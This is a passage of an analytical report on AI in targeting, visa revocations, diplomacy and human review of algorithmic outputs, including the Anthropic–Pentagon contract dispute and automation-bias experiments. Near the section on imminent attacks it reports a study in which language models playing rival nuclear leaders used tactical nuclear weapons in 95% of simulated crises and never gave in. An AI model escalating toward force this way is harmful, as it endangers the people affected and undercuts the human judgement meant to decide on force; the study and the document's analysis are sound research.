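*Making a Combatant* (2026), a conference paper on Palantir and NATO, goes further than Klonowska. It argues that platforms such as Palantir's Maven for NATO help to make the category "combatant" as well as helping officers apply it. They do this through choices about which databases can exchange data, how analysts label what they see, where the risk thresholds lie and what the interface does by default. The paper uses Sullivan's idea of infra-legalities, and its political conclusion is that private companies take part in setting legal norms without the usual democratic oversight.

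Suppose an analyst must label each person seen near a rocket launcher "hostile", "friendly" or "unknown", and the software keeps tracking anyone labelled "unknown". A farmer who lives beside the launcher will appear in the data every day. Under the treaty's rule on doubt he is a civilian, but the form has no "civilian" option, and each sighting may move him up the list of people to investigate. This can happen even if nobody at the company that designed the form had any view about farmers.

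This account shows convincingly how a default can reverse a legal presumption, but it fits the known use of Maven in Iran less well. Many of the targets there were fixed sites such as command centres and air defences, so the category in question was usually "military objective" rather than "combatant". Armies also kept target files with crude labels long before they bought software from Palantir, though labels now spread faster and Palantir helps design the form.

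The opposing argument is that armies break the law less often when they have better information. Albergotti makes this argument using the case of Minab, where the facts that would have saved the school were public. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automated checks against services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomaly. Such a check would need few resources. It would also avoid most of the problems with encoding a legal standard, because the software would only have to flag conflicts between sources, such as a building listed as a barracks in one and a school in another, without judging whether the building was a lawful target.

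The check protects people if a conflict blocks the strike until somebody resolves it, but tired officers will learn to click past the warning if it is just one more on a crowded screen. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reports on Gaza that such systems already help identify and select targets, and that their speed can weaken the oversight meant to catch errors.

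Better accuracy can also come with more harm. If an army makes 100 strikes and 2% hit the wrong target, it makes two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes, the army makes ten. The law assesses each attack separately, so a lawyer might fairly call this an improvement in compliance, although more civilians would probably die.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also try to limit the use of their software openly, in a contract. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract from July 2025, and its terms of service restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded during a renegotiation in 2026 that the contract drop those restrictions and allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires other Pentagon suppliers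 to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Two courts then reached different results on two versions of the designation, each made under a different law. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The September ruling still stood in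 mid-November.

The Pentagon has a serious argument. The laws of war bind states, and an elected government answers for how it fights, while a company's terms of service are a private document that the company can rewrite. A commander should not discover mid-operation that a supplier disapproves of it. One can reply on Anthropic's behalf that "any lawful use" lets the government decide what is lawful, in areas where the law is unsettled and the people affected may never learn enough to sue. A company may also know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task. And a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier, which is a much milder response than making its other contractors remove the product.

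The appeals court's concern about influence is hard to limit to Anthropic, because any company that trains a model influences its output, whether or not it writes restrictions into a contract. Klonowska similarly says in her interview that design choices affect whether users can comply with the law, although humanitarian law does not apply directly to companies. She adds that the dispute revealed how little AI companies knew about how their systems were used, and that states have not made clear how they ensure that the technology meets legal norms.

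Anthropic's two restrictions would not have addressed most of the problems with Maven. According to reports on Minab, people approved the strike, so it did not involve a fully autonomous weapon. Neither restriction covers old labels, preset thresholds or the time an officer has for review. The Pentagon's alternative, "any lawful use", doesn't address these problems either, because an officer can use a tool for a lawful purpose and still be misled by it.

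The Pentagon has since agreed with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to use their models on classified networks, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, has said it will never again depend on a single model. This should stop one company from dictating terms. But a different model may rank the same targets differently or emphasise different points when summarising the same intelligence. Replacing Claude is therefore a larger change than most of the tinkering Klonowska describes, and the Pentagon would need to compare the old and new models on the same cases before commanders rely on the replacement.

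## Diplomacy: visa revocation, treaty negotiation and decisions to use force

A targeting system like Maven mainly detects objects, whereas foreign ministries mostly interpret words to judge what a visa holder has posted, what a treaty means or what another government intends. Software can process far more text than a ministry's staff can, and in 2025 the US State Department reportedly planned to use it to identify foreign students whose visas it should revoke.

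### "Catch and Revoke"

On 6 March 2025, Axios reported a State Department plan to use AI to revoke student visas. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the report, *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students*, AI would review student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas after its attack on Israel in October 2023. Officials would also search government databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students for visa holders arrested at protests. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit by the United Auto Workers and two other unions, quotes Axios as saying that the AI-assisted reviews covered tens of thousands of accounts. It also cites a State Department cable sent six days before the Axios report, titled "Catch and Revoke: National Security Through Timely Processing of Visa Systems Messages".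 The cable's title suggests the more routine task of dealing faster with alerts that already reach the department.

American immigration law gave officials several grounds to act. The first two in the table make someone deportable, and the last lets the government cancel a visa. The first two appear in a court filing by the American Association of University Professors, *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026).

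| Ground | What the law requires | What a program reading posts would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | The person endorses or espouses terrorist activity, or persuades others to | Whether the words approve of violence, and whether the author means them |
| Foreign policy | Reasonable ground to believe that the person's presence or activities would seriously harm foreign policy | How other countries will react, which no post contains |
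| Visa revocation | The Secretary of State's discretion, "at any time" | Nothing, because the law sets no test |

Under the foreign policy ground, officials can rely on a person's lawful beliefs, statements or associations only if the Secretary of State personally determines that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, and a program cannot make that determination for him.

A keyword search for "Hamas" would return a post praising the October attack, a post condemning it and a link to a newspaper article. It would miss a post that celebrated the attack with only a picture. A text classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labelled, can do better because it uses the surrounding words. But those people have to decide whether sharing a post endorses it, and whether a slogan with several meanings is a call for violence.

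Testimony by John Armstrong, the senior official in the State Department's consular bureau, shows how such labels might look. Lawyers asked him which statements the ban on endorsing or supporting terrorist groups could cover. He said "from the river to the sea" was basically a call for genocide. A call to limit military aid to Israel could be covered, in his opinion, and calling Israel an apartheid state might be, depending on the whole case. A model trained on labels like these could flag a student's post asking Congress to vote down an arms sale. Another official could label the same post differently by following the department's web page, which says that criticizing Israel in the way other countries are criticized is not antisemitic.

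Even a good classifier would raise mostly false alarms, like the detector that searched for rare targets in the Maven example. The unions' complaint quotes an estimate of 1.5 million foreign students in the United States. Suppose one in a thousand had endorsed terrorism online, and a model found 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 students correctly and about 15,000 wrongly, so about one alert in twelve would be correct.

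### How officials chose the names

Court records describe a process that used much less software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) sets out the facts that both sides accepted. After two executive orders in January 2025, an intelligence office within ICE received more than 5,000 names of people involved in protests related to Israel, including US citizens. At least three-quarters of the leads came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The office wrote 100 to 200 reports, and ICE referred 10 to 50 cases to the State Department.

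The office was looking for people "supporting terrorist organizations", but nobody gave its head, Peter Hatch, a definition of the phrase. He testified that his analysts only looked for indicators and did not judge whether an activity supported terrorism. The office normally wrote a report on everyone it reviewed, but this time the list was so long that the office reported only on people who had taken part in protests. The lack of time therefore helped to make protesting a criterion, although it is not in the statute.

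Someone more senior therefore had to make the legal judgement. According to AAUP, the ICE official who signed the referral letters approved every one he received. Armstrong, who reviewed them at the State Department, had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism. The trial judge in AAUP's case, William Young, called the process "essentially frictionless". Officials did reject cases, however. The analysts took no further action on about 95% of the names, and between 25% and 30% of referrals about visa holders led to no revocation or finding of removability, because the State Department wanted more information or thought the evidence was too weak. Without a definition of antisemitism, it is hard to say what standard officials were applying.

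Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to resolutions about Israel. ICE's report on her included the article, a Canary Mission profile and a news story about a suspended student group. The State Department memo recommending that she lose her visa acknowledged that ICE had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting a terrorist organisation. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation. Automation bias can't explain his decision, because the memo plainly pointed out the missing evidence.

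The process took two days for Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate with a green card (permanent residence). ICE issued its report on 6 March 2025, and by the evening of 8 March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had approved the finding against him and agents had arrested him at home. Armstrong noted in the memo that ICE had identified no other ground for deporting Khalil, such as material support for terrorism.

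### How much of it was AI

The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York states in the government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that three green-card holders named in the unions' lawsuit "were not identified through the use of any surveillance technology or screening program". The government had an interest in saying this because it wanted the case dismissed, but the statement agrees with the trial evidence about the list of names. It doesn't cover students on visas, such as Öztürk.

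The unions allege that the government's wider programme uses AI to monitor the posts of every visa holder. The government replies that its social media vetting covers applicants in certain visa categories, and that the unions have lumped together agencies that use different technologies for different purposes. Rubio said in late March 2025 that he might have revoked more than 300 visas, and by November a White House official put the number in the tens of thousands. It is unclear how many of those revocations began with an AI alert.

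Officials also used simpler methods. After the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the deputy secretary of state asked the public to send him foreigners' comments making light of it. The State Department later published six examples of people whose visas it had revoked. Earlier that year, thousands of students had lost visas after the government searched for their names in a national crime database. This crude search probably affected far more students than the list of protesters did.

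People changed their behaviour whether or not the AI worked as reported. In a UAW survey summarised in the government's brief, 217 of 257 non-citizens said they had changed their social media activity because of the programme. Worried members were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be lower. One student who sued the government had stopped attending protests and deleted her main account. She still showed support for Palestinians in public only by wearing watermelon earrings, which she could take off quickly.

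Deleting posts may not help a student who later needs a new visa. In May 2025, the State Department told consular officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence, affected the credibility of applicants travelling to Harvard. In June, it told all student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public. A lack of posts can thus become a proxy too, although a student may have none only because she has read about the programme.

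### The rulings on speech and visas

AAUP and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the government's conduct in a Massachusetts court. In September 2025, after a nine-day trial, Judge Young found that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling out pro-Palestinian speakers to frighten others into silence. He entered judgment on 22 January 2026. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* (2026) says he ordered the administration to stop arresting and deporting the groups' members for their advocacy. AAUP's appeal brief gives a more exact account, in which Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside, but refused the injunction the plaintiffs wanted and imposed a different remedy that they had not requested. Both sides appealed, and AAUP filed its main brief in August 2026.

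Young ruled on the policy but not on the statutes. Stanford University's student newspaper and the student with the earrings brought a second case, which challenged the statutes. On 28 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the foreign policy ground and the revocation power are both unconstitutional when the government uses them to punish protected speech.

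Government witnesses denied having any policy of revoking visas over protected speech. Rubio publicly argued that nobody has a right to a student visa, and that the government should ask whether it would have let someone in had it known then what it knows now. This argument is reasonable for applicants abroad, whom states turn away for many reasons, but weaker for people already living in the country, because it replaces the legal tests for deportation with a guess about what a visa officer would have done. Khalil no longer even depended on a student visa. The government was still trying to deport him in August 2026, and a federal appeals court had ruled that he must first take his arguments through the immigration system.

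The unions' case is the one most directly about AI. Its judge is Alvin Hellerstein, who also handled the New York lawsuit over ICE's detention practices. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November 2026. In March, a court mostly rejected the government's attempt to dismiss another lawsuit, over the mass revocation of student visas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026).

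The two rulings on speech would protect students equally whether officials found them through AI or on a website, because the rulings concern the punishment of speech, not how officials discovered it. But a case involving AI would be harder to prove. The plaintiffs in Massachusetts had memos, referral letters and a handwritten note as evidence. If a classifier had picked the names, they would also have needed its training labels and threshold.

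### Treaty and negotiation tools

Few of the other diplomatic uses have progressed as far as visa screening.

| Use | Status |
|---|---|
| Searching visa holders' posts with AI (United States) | Reported, but the extent is unclear |
| Drafting replies to routine consular emails (Britain) | In use, with officers approving or editing each reply |
| AI-generated spokesperson for consular news (Ukraine) | In use since 2024 |
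| General chatbots for briefings, translation and drafting | In use by individual diplomats |
| Predicting states' behaviour in the UN General Assembly (Germany) | Trial |
| Comparing a country's past treaties before a negotiation | Proposed in 2020 |
| Rehearsing talks against a simulated counterpart | Proposed |

Pavel Slunkin, a former diplomat, makes the case for these tools in *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025). He writes that the time for assessing a crisis has shrunk from days or weeks to hours and sometimes minutes. The British email tool handles questions about lost passports and marriage documents, so staff can concentrate on citizens who have been detained or need evacuating. An officer who knows the rules can check a reply to such a question in a minute.

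Treaty work involves more interpretation. *High-Tech International Law* (Deeks, 2020) imagines the United States preparing to negotiate an extradition treaty with Russia, which has 50 such treaties with other countries. Software compares the 50 texts, identifies the average treaty and picks out unusual terms, so the American team can anticipate what Russia will ask for. The team also studies Russian social media to see which clauses will be controversial. During a break in the talks, it runs emotion-recognition software on secretly filmed video to judge when the Russians had been lying. Deeks, an American law professor, wrote that government lawyers were not using such technologies at the time.

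Comparing treaty texts is the most useful part of this scenario, but the most common clause can mislead. Suppose that 35 of a country's 50 treaties, all signed before 2000, let either side refuse to hand over someone accused of a political offence. The other 15, all signed since 2005, never allow a terrorist bombing to count as a political offence. A tool would report the older clause as standard because it appears in 70% of the treaties. A negotiator who relied on that figure would prepare for a position the country gave up twenty years ago.

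A similar problem arises when two countries dispute what an existing treaty means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Later practice counts if it shows that the parties agree on an interpretation. A language model learns from available legal material, and large, rich countries publish much more of it than small ones. If most of that material supports one reading of a clause, the model may present that reading as settled, without mentioning any dissent. A lawyer at a small foreign ministry might then concede a point that her government has disputed for decades in unpublished letters.

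A ministry can reduce this risk fairly easily. The tool can show when each treaty was signed and which states objected, and the lawyer can ask it for the best argument against its first answer, though she still has to know that a second answer might exist.

Small ministries may nevertheless have the most to gain. Deeks expects tools that are cheap and easy to use to help weaker states catch up, although more advanced ones will probably widen the gap. A ministry with four lawyers may receive a 200-page draft in a foreign language on Friday and have to respond on Monday. Software can translate it and list the clauses that conflict with the country's existing treaties. The lawyers will need to check that list, but without it they might not get through the annexes. Putting a confidential draft into a foreign company's chatbot could, however, reveal the ministry's position.

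### Predicting a vote at the United Nations

The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the German Foreign Office ran a pilot project to test whether AI could predict how states would behave in the UN General Assembly, using negotiations over a cybercrime resolution as the case. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the results "still too vague" but says the method has potential. It also reports no reliable sign, as of January 2022, that anyone was systematically using AI in diplomatic negotiations.

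An accuracy figure for such a forecast means little without a baseline. The General Assembly's 2019 resolution on cybercrime passed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Guessing "yes" for every state that took part would have been right 46% of the time. Guessing that each state would vote with its usual allies would presumably have been right much more often, and any experienced diplomat can do that without a model. A model is useful only if it improves on that second guess, especially for the few undecided governments.

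The SWP study also points out that machine learning finds patterns, not causes. A model might correctly predict that a country will abstain without showing what would change its vote, which is what a negotiator wants to know. The study is more positive about using AI to generate scenarios. Its historical example is the customs union that Germany and Austria tried to set up in 1930 and 1931, then abandoned after other countries intervened. A list of possible reactions might have helped the German negotiators prepare, while leaving them to judge which were likely.

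Slunkin would go much further, imagining AI agents that play both sides of a negotiation thousands of times, then advise that a certain combination of offers "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". Real negotiations happen once, so nobody could check that figure against a record of similar cases. It would measure how often the simulated diplomats reached a deal, and a minister could easily mistake it for a fact about the real ones.

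### Estimates of an imminent attack

The mistake would be far more serious if the prediction concerned war. The UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers think this right includes acting just before an imminent attack, while others reject any right to strike first. The classic test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the destruction of the steamboat *Caroline* in 1837. It requires the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

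Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test in 2012. He listed factors to weigh, including how immediate the threat is, how probable an attack is, how much damage it would do, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it with less harm. Software that estimates an adversary's intentions mainly addresses how probable an attack is. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a neighbour will attack within a year. There may be months left for diplomacy, so the attack is probably not imminent. A 30% chance of a missile launch within the hour could be a stronger case for acting, but a screen that turned red at 60% would flag the first threat and not the second.

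Such a model would also have to rely on proxies, because nobody can observe intent. In the early 1980s, the KGB told its officers abroad to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights on late at night in government buildings, but lights can also stay on because of a budget deadline. More dangerously, some proxies change in response to what the watching state does. If one country sees troop movements and puts its own forces on alert, its neighbour may move more troops in response, which will raise the first country's estimate of the chance of attack.

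In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2019), Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray thought governments would inevitably use machine learning to help decide whether to resort to force. They thought it could make some decisions more accurate and easier to defend, but could also lead to unjustified wars through error or deliberate abuse. One practical precaution would be to keep the software's estimate separate from the legal conclusion. The software could report the evidence that an attack is coming, its likely timing and the most plausible innocent explanation. The lawyers and ministers who must justify the legal conclusion would then decide whether the attack is "imminent".

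Language models raise a further concern because they can recommend a response as well as estimate a threat. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in.

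These were invented crises in which nobody could die, and the models may have treated them as a game to win. Human players also escalate in war games, so the 95% would be more informative alongside results for people facing the same crises. The format also matters, because a ladder ranks actions by severity, whereas under the law of self-defence a state must first establish that force is necessary. A ministry that wanted advice from a model could test whether the model's recommendations change when it has to assess necessity first.

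## How often human reviewers correct the system

In almost every case so far, a person had to approve the software's output before anyone acted on it, but how much that person could do about a mistake varied widely.

| System | What the reviewer sees | Time for review | What the reviewer can change | If the reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HART (Durham police) | A high, moderate or low rating | No published figure | One person's treatment | The officer decides, but only a moderate rating opened Checkpoint |
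| hessenDATA (Hesse police) | Linked police records | No published figure | Whether to follow up a link | The officer drops the lead |
| Cerberus (UK border) | A simplified result without the grounds | 10 to 15 seconds | One lead | The officer lets the passenger go |
| RCA (ICE) | A recommendation on detention | No published figure | One detention decision | A supervisor decides |
| Mobile Fortify (ICE) | Name, nationality and any deportation order | No published figure | One arrest | Unclear, because officials reportedly called a match "definitive" |
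| Lavender (IDF) | A marked person and often his voice on a call, by officers' accounts | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | One target | The officer rejects the target |
| Maven (US military) | Labelled objects and ranked weapons | About 14 minutes of staff time per target, a rough estimate from exercises | One label or strike | The analyst or commander rejects it |
| Student visa revocations (US) | A memo summarising the evidence | Two days in one case | The case, and what counts as antisemitism | The official declines to revoke |

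Most of these reviewers could reject a single output but could not change the legal interpretation behind it. The exception was the visa officials, who used little software and had no set definition of antisemitism to follow. One of them still revoked Rümeysa Öztürk's visa despite the missing evidence, so letting reviewers decide the legal question does not guarantee a good decision.

The 20-second review time reported for Lavender may be wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say they think reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders had decided to require. If so, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than how quickly officers applied it.

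### Three ways a review can fail

A reviewer can accept a wrong output. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the incidents to software error, human error and an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

A reviewer can also override a correct output. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

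Finally, a reviewer can check the facts behind an output correctly but rely on a mistaken reading of the law. Suppose a border officer could see that Cerberus had marked a passenger amber because of her unusual route. The officer looks up the route, confirms that hardly anyone takes it, and searches her. The facts are right, but an unusual route may not be enough for reasonable suspicion.

Training and extra time can reduce the first two mistakes, because a reviewer who looks longer, or knows where the software tends to fail, has a better chance of getting the facts right. They may not help with a mistaken legal reading. With ten minutes instead of fifteen seconds, the border officer would confirm unusual routes more reliably, and might search more people on inadequate grounds. Legal training would help only if the officer could also see the criteria and get someone to change them. Kahn and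 colleagues similarly argue that if senior people write standing procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those senior people and not with a biased operator.

Even on questions of fact, a review can add more errors than it removes. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and r the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After the review,

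share of decisions that are wrong = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

The review therefore reduces the number of errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r. In an invented example, a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 10% of right ones:

| | 10% of outputs wrong | 30% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 before review | 100 | 300 |
| Errors corrected | 60 | 180 |
| Errors added | 90 | 70 |
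| Errors after review | 130 | 190 |

The same reviewer improves the bad system and makes the better one worse. This count treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. If the outputs were targets for air strikes, the reviewer in the first column would spare 60 people wrongly marked as fighters but let 90 fighters go, and many people would accept that trade-off. The formula also assumes that someone knows which outputs are right. If the developers have labelled arrests as offences, as HART's did, a reviewer could match every label and leave that legal mistake uncorrected.

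### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in security decisions. They surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer.

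Participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the moderate group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

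However, switching is not in itself a mistake, since the advice was often right. The curve is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who does so wrongly. In the practice rounds, the average participant correctly identified 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could identify the aircraft from the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the lay group did so 9.0% of the time. In just the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age,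 sex and practice scores.

The gap is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years later, after many people had become familiar with AI's mistakes through chatbots. They also got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the lay group. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, and Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. The cadets are also future officers rather than experienced ones, and their mistakes in the survey could not kill anyone.

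Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of rounds. That figure looks too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The lay group's percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds, and 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45% of them, would produce about 1,580 advice rounds in total. Someone who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they include only people who changed their answer.

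The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), with little difference between AI and human advisers. The lay group barely distinguished between the two descriptions. A military may therefore get more sensible decisions from trained users if it tells them how a model performed in tests, provided the tests resemble the setting where they will use it.

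### Risk scores and stereotypes

Unlike identifying an aircraft as friendly, a custody or detention decision involves weighing risk against other things, such as a person's liberty. Advice about risk can change how people do this weighing. In a 2021 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2,140 lay people made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and granting government loans. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score gave risk more weight, which reduced the amount of aid in the loan decisions by 8.3%. Green (2021) writes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people make this shift without realising it. A custody officer who receives an accurate rating and is free to ignore it could therefore still apply the law differently.

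Reviewers may also accept advice about some people more readily than about others. *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports a test of this in the Netherlands, in which 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, though participants may still have deferred too much to both the algorithm and the expert.

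In a second study, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. A third study, of 1,345 civil servants, did not find this selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, the effect may fade as officials forget the scandal.

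Evidence from real work also shows that professionals choose which advice to follow. In studies that Green reviews, American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. ICE officers often rejected the RCA's advice to release people but hardly ever its advice to detain them. An average override rate would hide this pattern and could make ICE's officers look independent, although most of their overrides were of advice to release people.

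In a study Green cites, police in London trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. These officers may differ from the judges partly because a judge has a view about whom to release before seeing a score, while an officer looking at a stranger's face has little other information.

### Do explanations help?

Showing reviewers how the system reached an output could help them tell when it is wrong. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 criminal investigators at a British agency, who asked for written justifications and confidence scores. One said he would prefer a tool that indicated when its output was uncertain. The investigators also wanted software that could adapt when government guidance changed, which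 matters for keeping its interpretation of the law up to date.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people in a simulated predictive policing task. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes from ordinary police work and chose which of four places officers should patrol. An AI assistant then recommended a place, and participants made a final choice. Some saw no explanation for the recommendation, while others saw a written one, a visual one or both. The explanations covered factors such as past crime, geography and weather, and the assistant's confidence.

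No type of explanation helped people follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Retired officers who saw the combined explanation rated their trust in the assistant at about 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others, but their decisions were no better. Only 12 officers were spread over four versions, so the higher figure may come from about three people. The result for lay people is more reliable because each version had 45 of them.

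On average, the officers chose the right place in four of the eight rounds and the lay people in three. The assistant recommended the right place in four, so the officers would have done equally well by accepting every recommendation. But the researchers had to decide in advance which places were "right", because nobody can know where a crime would have happened. An officer with a good reason to choose somewhere else could still be marked wrong.

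Participants' comments suggest why the explanations failed. About half of the officers said they worked out their own answer before looking at the recommendation. Twelve of the lay participants said they accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow. One retired officer thought that explanations could not make anyone trust a "fundamentally biased system". Explanations do not address that objection. An officer may learn from an explanation that past crime records led the model to a certain street, and still think police should not use those records to decide where to patrol.

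Green mentions a more promising technique, which is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. This can improve results but does not eliminate the problem, which appeared in both the aircraft and the patrol experiments even though participants gave their own answers first.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the draft of the EU's AI Act. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, without defining it precisely. He argues that such policies can make matters worse. His argument runs roughly as follows:

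1. Governments let agencies use algorithms that might be inaccurate, biased or too rigid, on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects people only if that person can spot bad outputs and supply the considerations the algorithm leaves out.
3. Most of the evidence shows that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The original dangers therefore remain.
5. The presence of a human reassures legislators and the public, and directs blame towards the front-line worker when something goes wrong.
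6. Oversight rules therefore help agencies to adopt flawed systems and avoid answering for them.

The third step has good support, but less than the other steps require. Most of the experiments used lay people, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Whether people can oversee a system seems to depend on the task and on what else they know about the case.

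The fifth step relies on examples. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the technology companies also blamed the operators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it. ICE similarly defended the RCA, which no longer recommended release, by saying that staff could override it. These examples show institutions using human oversight as an excuse, but not that they would have given up the software without that excuse.

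Green also argues that even perfect reviewers would remove only the inaccurate outputs, not the harm done by a system that violates rights when it works as intended. They could even make the system harder to abolish by making it more respectable. This argument applies to a system that encodes a mistaken legal reading, since carefully checking each output would only make the system apply that reading more accurately.

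### Replies to Green

Unaided officials also make mistakes, and can be prejudiced in ways nobody records. Durham's custody officers forecast reoffending slightly less accurately than HART, and the Vincennes crew's own judgement was less reliable than the information from their ship's system. A fair test would compare officials using the software with the same officials working without it. Green accepts much of this, citing evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, and he does not want governments to give up algorithms entirely. But software also repeats a single mistake across every case, as Cerberus would with a rule based on prejudice.

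Another reply is that people can exercise control before the system runs. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends this view for weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. He argues that commanders remain in control, and responsible, if they set suitable limits on targets and operations beforehand. He compares this to setting his office thermostat to 72°F, which is still his choice of temperature even though the thermostat then turns the heating on and off without further input. He also imagines a smart thermostat that cools the room because he is wearing a thick sweater, which makes a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffer. Wood says he was still in control of the thermostat and was morally at fault for not thinking of his colleague.

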